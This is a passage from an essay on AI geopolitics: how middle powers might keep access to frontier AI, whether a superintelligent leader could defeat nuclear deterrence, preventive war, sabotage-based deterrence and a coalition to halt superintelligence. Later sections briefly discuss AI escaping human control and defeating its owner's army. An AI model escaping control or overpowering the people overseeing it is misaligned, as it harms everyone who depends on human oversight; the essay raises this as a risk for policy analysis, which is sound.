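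American law already limits what ASML can do. The company makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop production by banning the export of that part. The United States also claims authority over some equipment made abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rules. These laws can't force a sale, so the Dutch could still refuse to supply the leader, but they couldn't easily threaten to sell the machines to China instead. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government withheld the licence under American pressure.

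Even with very capable AI, the leader would probably need some time to make EUV machines without ASML, and a shortage of chips would slow the AI in the meantime. ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology around 2019. American firms would start with the light source and know what works. As a rough guess, suppose they needed ten years at today's pace, six for research and design and four for building, testing and installing machines. If AI made the research ten times as fast and the physical work twice as fast, which are also guesses, they would need 2.6 years. If research became a hundred times as fast, they would still need just over two. Only much faster physical work, probably by robots, could bring the total well below two years.

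The Dutch therefore have a few years of leverage, and an intelligence explosion could use those years up. In RAND's simulations, denying hardware to a leader also achieved less once it was far ahead. But using the leverage early is risky, because an American government that expected a cut-off would start work on a replacement at once. Brookings argues that middle powers shouldn't use these supplies to exert pressure at all, and should rely on mutual dependence to make everyone more careful. That seems right while access is secure. But if the leader had already begun to shut its allies out, restraint would only give it time to find other suppliers.

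Taiwan could do more damage than the Netherlands, because its factories make the chips themselves. But it depends on American help to deter a Chinese attack, so a threat to stop supplying the United States would be hard to believe. Most other states have no comparable position and can't build one quickly, since TSMC has been building its own since 1987. Chatham House acknowledges that nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s. It advises governments to concentrate on one or two specialities and to block foreign takeovers of companies in those fields.

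### Siding with a leader

Aligning with the leading AI state costs less money than any other strategy and gives the quickest access. Chatham House's main example is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up on full independence in AI and used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. In return it got American models and a large role in American infrastructure. A poorer country would have less to offer and could expect worse terms.

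An aligned state may also have to adopt its patron's rules and give up technology from the other side. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, expected that if the superpowers began to treat AI mainly as a military resource, they would share it only with a trusted circle. To join, a middle power would have to be a state the superpowers would lose a lot by cutting off, and it would need hardened data centres and strict export controls to protect what it received. A good relationship is not enough, since the American order of June 2026 made no exception even for close allies.

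Forethought's newsletter recommends a less trusting form of alignment with the United States. Forethought assumes that the United States will probably build superintelligence first, but that China might do so instead or win the industrial race that follows. It therefore argues that democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should help the United States but insist on continued access in return, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. They should also build a relationship with China, both as a fallback and to show Washington that they could take their chips and diplomatic support elsewhere. Forethought concedes that almost no government would consider this today.

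A state's threat to change sides only has force while the race between the United States and China is close. If the United States pulled far ahead, it would no longer need help to beat China, and China would have no equally good AI to offer. American law already limits sales of chip equipment to China, and Washington may soon ask its partners not to join competing initiatives. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that would bar signatories from also joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The government may never send the letter, and its immediate target is a Chinese organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording is broad enough to cover a joint project between Europe and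 Japan.

### Hedging with open models

Some states would rather not choose between the United States and China. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI Competition*, argues that Southeast Asian countries do better in an uncomfortable position between the two than as the declared partner of either, because open alignment would reduce their options and put them in danger. Japan is an American ally but still hedges. It uses Nvidia's chips and American cloud services, but also pays for Japanese-language models for government use.

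According to Chatham House, hedging suits states such as Japan and Singapore, which have enough experts to combine systems from several countries. A state that hedges has to buy software that works with rival products, keep its data in portable formats, and arrange replacements before it needs them. Hedging may also make every supplier suspicious, especially in defence.

Hedging works only if at least one of the alternatives is good. According to *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, open models soon follow however far the frontier moves. On this view, only the United States and China need to win the race, and everyone else can get AI that is good enough. That may be true for tax offices and schools, but not for defence. Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives* that attackers may have models close to the frontier, stolen or otherwise, and that a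 country whose AI is weaker than its enemies' has a security problem even if its AI would have been excellent a year ago.

Open models could also fall further behind the frontier. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by stopping chip smuggling and distillation. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, states that rely on them as a hedge would then be one or two years behind the frontier too. In the German factory example, the owner keeps 50 because an open model worth 60 a year is available. If that model were worth only 20, while the frontier model was worth 100, the owner would keep 10. Falling back on open models protects other states least in Chokepoint World.

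### Data centres, shares and adoption

A state with cheap power can invite AI companies to build data centres on its territory. Chatham House notes that the Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Sweden, Finland and Canada have cool climates that reduce the cost of cooling. Forethought suggests that the host ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in exchange. The host could cut off the electricity if the company broke its promise, and the company would gain a base outside its own government's reach.

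That last benefit is doubtful because, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026), whoever has legal authority over the developer has authority over the model, wherever it runs. If Washington ordered an American company to stop serving the host, the host would have chips but no frontier model to run on them. It could seize the chips and use them for open-weight models, which would have some value. The host's leverage also depends on a shortage of electricity elsewhere, so it would weaken as the leader built more power plants.

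Governments can also buy shares. Forethought imagines middle powers investing billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies in return for promises of access. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it began trading in November 2026, so 1 percent would cost about $15 billion. Norway or Abu Dhabi could afford that, but Kenya couldn't. Shareholders receive part of the profits however far ahead the company gets, so this is one of the few strategies that could pay more as the lead grows. But shares don't protect access if the company's government decides to end it. A dominant state could also freeze foreigners' shares, as Western governments did with roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

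Almost any country can try to adopt AI faster. *The Race Worth Winning*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls this the race that middle powers can still lead, because they have working economies and bureaucracies to transform. Forethought adds that companies don't want to lose a country that buys a lot of AI. But the country also comes to depend on the company. A hospital system rebuilt around one model is a valuable customer but easy to threaten. Wide adoption therefore works best alongside a fallback. It also puts pressure only on the companies, not on the government that can give them orders.

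A large market can also set conditions, as the EU does. Whether the EU's conditions change AI outside Europe is disputed. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that European privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems and saw no point in keeping a weaker version elsewhere. By contrast, an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents for Europeans. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be costly for signatories. Neither side claims that such rules can secure access. A company that dislikes them can leave, and it would lose less by leaving if Europe's share of world output were shrinking.

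### Building a model together

Leicht estimates that it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models, according to Reed's summary of an interview recorded in June 2026. That is $125 billion a year. If the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI, OpenAI's 10 to 15 percent of the working computing power corresponds to $100 billion to $150 billion, so the allies' budget would roughly match that of one leading developer today. But the frontier keeps getting more expensive. A rival that started at $125 billion and doubled its spending every year would spend nearly four times as much as the allies over the four years.

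No middle power could pay for this alone. The EU plans to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money, but they aren't expected to open until about mid-2028. South Korea has done well with limited funds, producing eight notable models in 2025 compared with 59 in the United States and 35 in China, but none matches the best. Forethought advises middle powers not to attempt frontier models because catching up would be so hard.

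*Capability club*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, proposes that the EU and states such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea pool their efforts. Members would fund joint research, share their computing centres and look for methods that need less money than today's, with AI for robots as one bet. If nobody finds a cheaper method, the club would have the same problem as a single middle power, on a larger scale. *Digital swing states*, in the Hindustan Times, argues for a smaller group, such as India, France and Japan, which would combine Indian engineers, French low-carbon power and Japanese hardware.

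Brookings proposes an even narrower project, which it calls modular sovereignty. States would share what requires scale, such as large training runs and data centres, and each would keep control of its own applications. They would focus on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls the system as well as what it costs. Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars, but much of the money could come from purchases that governments already make. EU public bodies spend roughly €2 trillion a year, so committing 1 percent of that to the project's products would provide €20 billion annually, twice the public money for the gigafactories.

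The project could start from Noetra, a Japanese effort to build AI for robots and industry, backed by 44 companies and organisations. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American permission to expand. Its robotics model is due around 2030, which is soon enough if AI progress is slow but probably too late in an intelligence explosion.

Brookings concludes that an AI coalition needs binding orders and clear responsibility. Airbus, a European company with a budget, products and binding orders from airlines, ended American dominance of large passenger aircraft. Gaia-X, a failed European cloud project, had a standards association and little capital, and nobody was responsible for delivering a product. An AI coalition may lack two advantages that Airbus had, though. Airbus had decades to catch up, and an airliner ten years behind the best can still carry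 passengers.

The leader might try to stop a shared model that succeeded. Leicht explained why in the interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If the allies released an open model that stayed four months behind the frontier, American companies would have only four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it, and American security agencies would have only four months to prepare before anyone in the world could use the new capabilities. A closed model shared among governments would provoke less resistance, but it would not help states outside the group.

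### What Britain's bomb bought

Britain once lost access to a decisive technology that it had helped to create, and later won it back. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, where the United States built the first atomic bombs, and in 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full cooperation would continue after the war. Congress didn't know of this secret promise when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which forbade sharing nuclear weapon secrets with any other country. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. In July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement, still in force, to share weapon designs and materials.

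Britain tried other kinds of leverage in between. It had a claim to uranium from the Belgian Congo, then the main source for both countries. In 1948 it let the United States take all of the Congo's output for two years and gave up its veto over American use of the bomb, but received only limited technical information in return. American bombers also used British airfields. Negotiations for a fuller partnership broke down after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British team at Los Alamos, confessed in January 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. The United States had a serious reason to worry about leaks, which is why Leicht stresses a middle power's ability to protect what it receives.

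Building its own bomb helped Britain gain access to American nuclear information, but not at once. Four weeks after the British test, the United States exploded a hydrogen device about 400 times as powerful. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and alarmed Americans now wanted their allies' scientific help. Britain tested an effective hydrogen bomb the next month. When Congress changed the law in 1958, it allowed the fullest sharing only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, and only Britain qualified. Britain's own programme made it eligible, but fear of the Soviet Union probably explains the timing.

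An AI equivalent would need a capable programme, security good enough to prevent leaks and a rival that the leader feared. A middle power, or more likely a group of them, would have to get close enough to the frontier to teach the leader something, but might not need to match it in everything. Britain's AI Security Institute already finds weaknesses in American models that their developers want to know about, and Japan has factory data that American firms lack.

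The timing is much less encouraging, since Britain needed almost six years to test a bomb and nearly twelve to regain full cooperation with the United States. Britain could tolerate the delay because even a simple atomic bomb is dangerous to a country with a better one. AI six years behind the frontier would be of little use against a leader whose systems kept improving, unless some level of AI turned out to be enough for a state's defence whatever the leader had. After full cooperation resumed in 1958, Britain came to rely on American designs and later on American missiles, and its submarines today carry Trident missiles from a shared American stock.

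### Divided interests

Gideon Rachman, a Financial Times columnist, doubts that middle powers can do much of this together. His column ran in November 2026 in The Straits Times as *The trouble with the middle powers project* and, in Spanish, in Búsqueda as *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*. It responded to Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, who had urged middle powers in January to act together or be "on the menu". Rachman grants that they have had some success. European governments paid for Ukraine's defence when American money stopped, and Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter aircraft together.

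But he expects them to stay dependent in technology, energy and diplomacy. Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, is worth about $24 billion, less than a sixtieth of Anthropic's value. Europe could burn less American gas by building more solar panels and batteries, but China makes most of those. The middle powers are also not united. For talks on Ukraine, Europeans proposed a team from five countries, the European Commission and the European Council. Japan and South Korea have long had strained relations, Brazil and Argentina have presidents at opposite ends of the political spectrum, and India would object to being called a middle power.

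Even if all states agree on the work, each has an incentive to leave it to the others. Suppose ten states could each pay 10 towards a shared model, and each contribution forced American companies to offer better terms worth 3 to each of the ten. If all paid, each would gain 30 and be 20 better off after its payment. A state that didn't pay while the others did would be 27 better off. If all ten reasoned this way, none would pay and none would gain. Brookings proposes to reserve the shared technology for members that contribute. That removes part of the problem, but states that paid nothing would still benefit from lower American prices when they buy.

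The leader can make the problem worse by offering one state a separate deal. The damage depends on what that state supplies. If Norway refused to host an American data centre, Sweden could take it, so the leader can play hosts against each other. But chips need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and a lot of South Korean memory, and a deal with one of these suppliers wouldn't replace the others. A coalition of chip suppliers would therefore be harder to break up than a coalition of customers or hosts. Its small size would also make negotiation easier, although Taiwan's dependence on American protection would remain its weak point.

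### States with nothing to withhold

Leicht expects low-income countries to have especially little leverage. The Belgian Congo shows that even a vital resource may not help. Its uranium was essential to the first bombs, but Belgium governed the territory and the Congolese had no part in the bargaining. A poor country today can at least choose its buyers if it controls its own mines and can resist outside pressure.

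Rivalry between the superpowers gives some of these states influence for now. Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticised Washington for courting a few rich states while largely ignoring Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, which influence their regions and may turn to China if the United States makes no real offer. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford University's institute for international studies, describes American leadership as a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads. As long as both superpowers want partners, a government can ask each of them for cheaper computing power, training for engineers and models that work in local languages. ECFR's club would give it a third supplier. The government's position would be much worse if one superpower won outright, because the winner would no longer have to compete for partners.

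The cheapest precaution is to keep copies of the best open-weight models and enough chips to run them for essential services. The country would still fall behind, but its clinics and tax offices wouldn't stop working if a foreign government ordered its AI access cut off. Neighbours could share the cost of the hardware and specialists, and negotiate with AI companies as a group, as small states already do when buying medicines.

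Joint buying has limits when supplies are short. COVAX, the international scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half, largely because rich countries had bought the early supply and India had restricted exports. A group of poor states could get a better price for AI that companies wanted to sell, but would have no way to obtain AI that the leader had decided to keep.

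## Could the leader subdue other states by force, and could they stop it first?

A state that produced most of the world's output would still be constrained by other states' nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the output of North Korea, but neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on matters it considers vital. Winter-Levy made these comparisons in an interview with 80,000 Hours, alongside Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official. The two argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that even a very large lead in AI won't let one state completely dominate its nuclear-armed rivals as long as nuclear deterrence lasts.

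### Finding every weapon

Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. To remove that ability, the leader would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry its launch orders, or build a defence that stops almost every missile.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works under water, the sea distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine to create false targets. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through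 narrow waters near Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says that even then the US Navy could not have carried out a successful disarming strike.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding them, because the United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine. But the countermeasures are cheap. A state can hang nets over roads, build decoy trucks and move the real ones at night, all without AI as good as the leader's.

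The attacker needs to be extraordinarily reliable because it has to find and destroy every target. Suppose a rival has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99^110, or about 33 percent. At 99.9 percent per target, it rises to about 90 percent, but a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since a decoy that fools the attacker once may fool it many times. The attacker also can't rehearse the strike to discover such failures in advance.

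A cyberattack on the rival's command system might delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for the remaining weapons. But nuclear states run several separate networks, and some of their command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Testing the attack on the real networks could look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may contain orders for a nuclear response if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed.

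Missile defences have about 30 minutes to stop missiles that travel at 20 times the speed of sound among decoys that cost less than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

However, a first strike and missile defences that are each imperfect could together stop almost all of a rival's warheads. If the rival has 300, the strike destroys 95 percent of them and the defences stop 80 percent of the rest, then only 3 arrive. Whether the prospect of losing three cities would deter a leader is a political question. Most academic specialists think that even a small surviving force is enough to deter, but American policymakers have long treated the difference between losing 2 cities and losing 20 as very important.

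### What superintelligence might add

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others with new drones or with cyberweapons that destroy their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrent would survive. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent as well, for example by tracking submerged submarines or intercepting nearly all missiles. The paper compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. Better weapons explain only some of that victory, though, because Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's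 population.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead could make a disarming strike possible. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, writing in a RAND collection (Mitre et al., 2025) that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them (cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that forthcoming work by Coates reaches a similar conclusion, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

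Deception shows how hard these effects are to predict. Hendrycks and his co-authors list a "fog of war machine", AI that hides a state's intentions and capabilities, among the weapons that might bring dominance. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks the same capability would help defenders hide their missiles and so preserve deterrence.

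Winter-Levy and Lalwani think much depends on whether the leader's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt. If it improves gradually, rivals have time to add decoys and quieter submarines, but in an intelligence explosion they might not. They would still notice some preparations, such as filling an ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors. But they couldn't see the leader getting better at analyzing satellite images it already has, so their mobile missiles might become vulnerable before they knew it. The case against a disarming strike is strong if AI improves gradually, and much weaker if the leader has a superintelligence far ahead of every rival's. Even then, a president would have to risk the country's survival on an AI's assessment that it had found every weapon.

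A rival that feared a disarming strike might disperse its missiles or let junior officers launch them, and both steps make accidents more likely. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that the winner of an AI race won't rule the world if deterrence survives, and that everyone, including the winner, is in danger if it doesn't.

### States without nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). The other 184 members of the United Nations have none. The United States promises to protect some of them, including Japan, South Korea and Germany, with its own arsenal, but that promise would not protect them from the United States itself. A leader could threaten a non-nuclear state's power grid, air defences and army without first having to find any nuclear-armed submarines.

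Some nuclear arsenals would be easier to defeat than others. Britain can launch its warheads only from its four submarines and usually has just one or two of them at sea, so a leader might have to find only one vessel.

Defeating a country's army is easier than governing the country afterward. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. But it fought with soldiers whose deaths mattered to voters, and it often couldn't tell insurgents from civilians. Cheap robots and AI surveillance could reduce both problems, so these defeats are weaker evidence about a superintelligent leader than about present-day armies. A leader also might not need to occupy a country if it could threaten to shut down the electricity until the government accepted its terms.

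### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. During those four years, communist governments backed by Moscow took control of much of eastern Europe, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost eleven months. The United States responded by flying in food and coal. The nuclear monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, but it didn't give Washington control over the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb.

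One reason was that the American arsenal was small, about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to bring about surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. An AI leader might face a similar limit at first, since its software could be ready years before it had enough drones or interceptors, but the limit would end once it had them.

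American planners also knew little about what was happening inside the Soviet Union. In mid-1949 the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the government didn't believe it was about to lose its monopoly. AI surveillance would probably give a leader a much better view of its rivals. If the leader saw that they were only weeks behind, it would have a stronger reason to act than Truman did.

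Winter-Levy stresses moral and political restraint. American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The same restraint could hold in a democracy with superintelligence, though perhaps not in a dictatorship. But subduing the Soviet Union in 1948 would have meant killing millions of people. A leader who could disable a rival's weapons with few deaths would face much weaker objections at home.

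### Why a rival might attack first

The other states could attack before the leader gained its full advantage. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in 2006 how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything relevant about each other. Suppose two equally strong states share something worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning all of it and would lose 10 in the fighting, so each could expect 40. One of them will soon have AI that lets it take everything. It could offer the other 45 forever, which would leave both better off than fighting today. But nothing would hold it to that offer once it could take all 100 with little loss. Unless something made the promise binding, the other state would have to choose between fighting now for an expected 40 and being left with nothing later.

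Patell and Guest give a condition under which a rival would attack. Let c be the rival's loss from a preventive war, V its loss if the leader destroyed its independence, and p the chance that a leader with peaceful intentions becomes aggressive once it has the power. The rival holds back only if p ≤ c/V. If it would lose a tenth as much from war as from subjugation, it attacks whenever it estimates that p is above 10 percent.

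This condition assumes that the leader will certainly gain a decisive advantage and that an attack will certainly prevent it. But a rival might see a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the leader will get it first, and a 30 percent chance that the leader would abuse it. The combined chance is 7.5 percent, which is below the 10 percent threshold, so the rival would not attack. If an attack had only an even chance of working, the threshold would rise to 20 percent. Against a nuclear-armed leader, c could be nearly as large as V, and then an attack would be justified only if the rival were almost certain that the leader would gain the advantage and abuse it.

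*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that a rival might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, expecting the war to stay limited. It concludes that racing to superintelligence carries a serious risk of war unless rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. The first two are unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. The third, a close race, carries the least risk of war, but it gives both sides a reason to cut corners on safety.

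Governments have considered preventive war before. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that the leader is more likely to attack a weaker state's AI programme than to have its own attacked.

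Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND are the most sceptical of the writers Patell and Guest cite on preventive war. Their 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* discusses six ways AI could cause the next big war and why it "probably won't". Such a war would be improbable partly because, before attacking, a government would need to be confident about a technology that doesn't yet exist, the leader's intentions and its own ability to stop the project. An intelligence explosion could remove much of the doubt about the technology but leave little time to resolve the other doubts.

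### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that rivals deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, no state tries to build superintelligence alone because others would disrupt the project with covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, physical attacks on data centres. They believe the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

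The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a dangerous AI project may look much like an ordinary one until late, because the same data centres train commercial models. Sabotage also has to happen before the project succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack. Sabotage may delay the project by only a few months, and the rival then has to decide whether to repeat it. Few states besides China and Russia could credibly make such a threat against the United States.

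Transparency could also have the opposite effect to the one Hendrycks and his co-authors want. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, 2025) predicts that the losing side will attack when it can see that waiting will weaken its position. Transparency helps if the leader stops at an agreed limit, but if the leader keeps going, its rivals can see when to attack.

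Forethought proposes a version that allies could negotiate. The United States would get chips, and its allies would get access to frontier AI and an agreed means of disabling American data centres if Washington withdrew that access. This would address the danger that the United States would keep its promise only until it had superintelligence. Forethought, which credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, admits that governments would consider it only once they had fully recognised what advanced AI meant for their security.

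The allies would have to trust that the mechanism would still work against a leader with superintelligence, since that leader would have strong reasons to find a way around it or keep copies of its AI elsewhere. The United States would have to trust that no ally would misuse the mechanism in an unrelated dispute and that no hacker could take it over. The United States might accept such terms while it badly needed Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines, but probably not once that need had passed.

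### A coalition for a halt

Katzke and Futerman think the superpowers could agree not to build superintelligence, because each should prefer mutual restraint to a race. They call this a trust dilemma. In an example with invented numbers, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state and a race is worth 2. A state that races alone gets only 3, because it still risks losing control of its AI, and one that holds back alone gets 1. If q is the chance that the other state races, restraint has an expected value of 4 − 3q and racing has one of 3 − q, so restraint is better when q is below one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the value of q.

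A way to check what the other side is doing would therefore be very valuable. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is doubtful while frontier companies train and sell general-purpose models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a verification system but assumes that the United States and China would lead it.

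Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens start from the possibility that other states won't stop the leader. They expect an AI race to end in a war between superpowers, AI escaping human control, or one superpower dominating everyone. A superpower's ally would usually make what they call the "Vassal's Wager", backing its patron and hoping for the best. For this to succeed, the patron has to win, avoid a catastrophic war, keep control of the AI and then respect the ally's independence. With odds of 60, 80, 80 and 70 percent for these steps, the wager has only about a 27 percent chance of succeeding.

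The four researchers therefore propose that middle powers form a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. If a country outside the agreement crossed a stated limit in AI research, all members would impose penalties together, rising from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of world output and 20 percent of world population. The EU, Japan and Britain together produce roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates but have only about 8 percent of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

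If the coalition grew, a superpower that joined could badly weaken the other, and both might prefer joining to being the last one outside. In *The Coalition*, MIRI points to the Second World War, when Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union despite deep hostility. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union, so nobody needed to forecast the threat. Members of an AI coalition would have to accept large losses because of a system that doesn't exist yet.

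Leicht considers the plan unrealistic. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he praises it for honestly setting out what a halt would take, including threats of sabotage against a former ally, but sees no way an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Washington could also offer individual members AI and military protection to leave the coalition. The coalition appeals only to governments that value a halt more than the frontier models they would give up, and many governments want those models badly. The Lowy Institute's *Middle powers talk big* describes governments as unwilling to act even on Carney's less demanding call for middle powers to cooperate.

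The plan also depends, by its own account, on acting early. A superpower that expected superintelligence within a few years might accept huge temporary losses for a chance of permanent dominance. Sanctions could then fail, leaving the coalition to choose between giving up and using force. Its claim to self-defence would be legally contentious, since the UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and research inside another country is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. *Article XII* of MIRI's draft treaty, published on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, also allows "protective actions" against violators, but only as a last resort except in emergencies.

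### Who bears the risk

Rendall and his co-authors identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China: either could lose, the competition could cause a war, or humans could lose control of the AI. Only the first falls mainly on the countries that choose to race. A war could begin with attacks on data centres, so a state that had invited American companies to build them on its territory would become a target. Taiwan would be in danger because of its chip factories. If the war became nuclear, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far away. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, most of them through famine. That figure depends on uncertain assumptions about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

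Losing control of the AI would threaten the leader as well. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat every other army could presumably defeat its owner's, so a government that believes AI could bring it military dominance should also believe in this danger. That government can at least choose to take the risk, while Malawi and Laos would face the same danger with no prospect of winning and no means of stopping the project. About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and can't vote for the government that would decide whether to continue.

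## Could a dominant state bind itself to leave others free?

Most states can't stop the leading state's AI project by force, so their independence may depend on whether that state can credibly promise to leave them alone. It has to make this promise while other states can still hurt it, and keep the promise after they no longer can.

Suppose the leader promises to respect a neighbour's control of its own ports. Breaking the promise today would bring the leader a gain of 5 and a loss of 10 from reduced trade and angry allies, so the neighbour can believe it. If dominance raises the gain to 500 and the loss stays at 10, the leader will be 490 better off by breaking its word. The neighbour can foresee this, so the promise isn't a credible commitment, one that others have reason to expect the leader to keep. The loss might also shrink, since a leader that no longer needs foreign trade suffers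 little when others withhold it.

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. By then Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and Vladimir Putin had succeeded Boris Yeltsin, who had signed for Russia.

Patell and Guest name both kinds of change. In the "power shift problem", the gains from breaking a promise come to exceed the losses, as in the example of the ports. In the "type shift problem", the leading state's intentions change, because new leaders take office or the same leaders want more once they can have it. The penalty for breaking the promise therefore has to be large enough to deter the most aggressive government the leading state might ever have.

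### Paying to be believed

One way governments make their promises more credible is by "tying hands", which means arranging to suffer if they break their word. For example, a president might make a promise in public so that voters and other governments will hold it against him if he breaks it.

In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive leader gains V from destroying a rival's independence and loses m if it breaks a promise not to, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. A rival that expects the leader to break its promise starts a war in which each side loses c. An aggressive leader will therefore always make the promise, because even if it has to keep it, it ends up with 0 instead of losing c. A peaceful leader makes the same promise, so the rival can't tell from the promise which kind of leader it faces. The promise reassures the rival only if m is large enough to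 make an aggressive leader keep it.

The damage to a leader's reputation is probably too small to make a dominant state keep a promise to leave others free. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they gained from it, and foreign governments can punish only a state that still needs them. Breaking the promise would still do some damage, because a country that could grow rich peacefully would lose something by having to rule as a tyrant.

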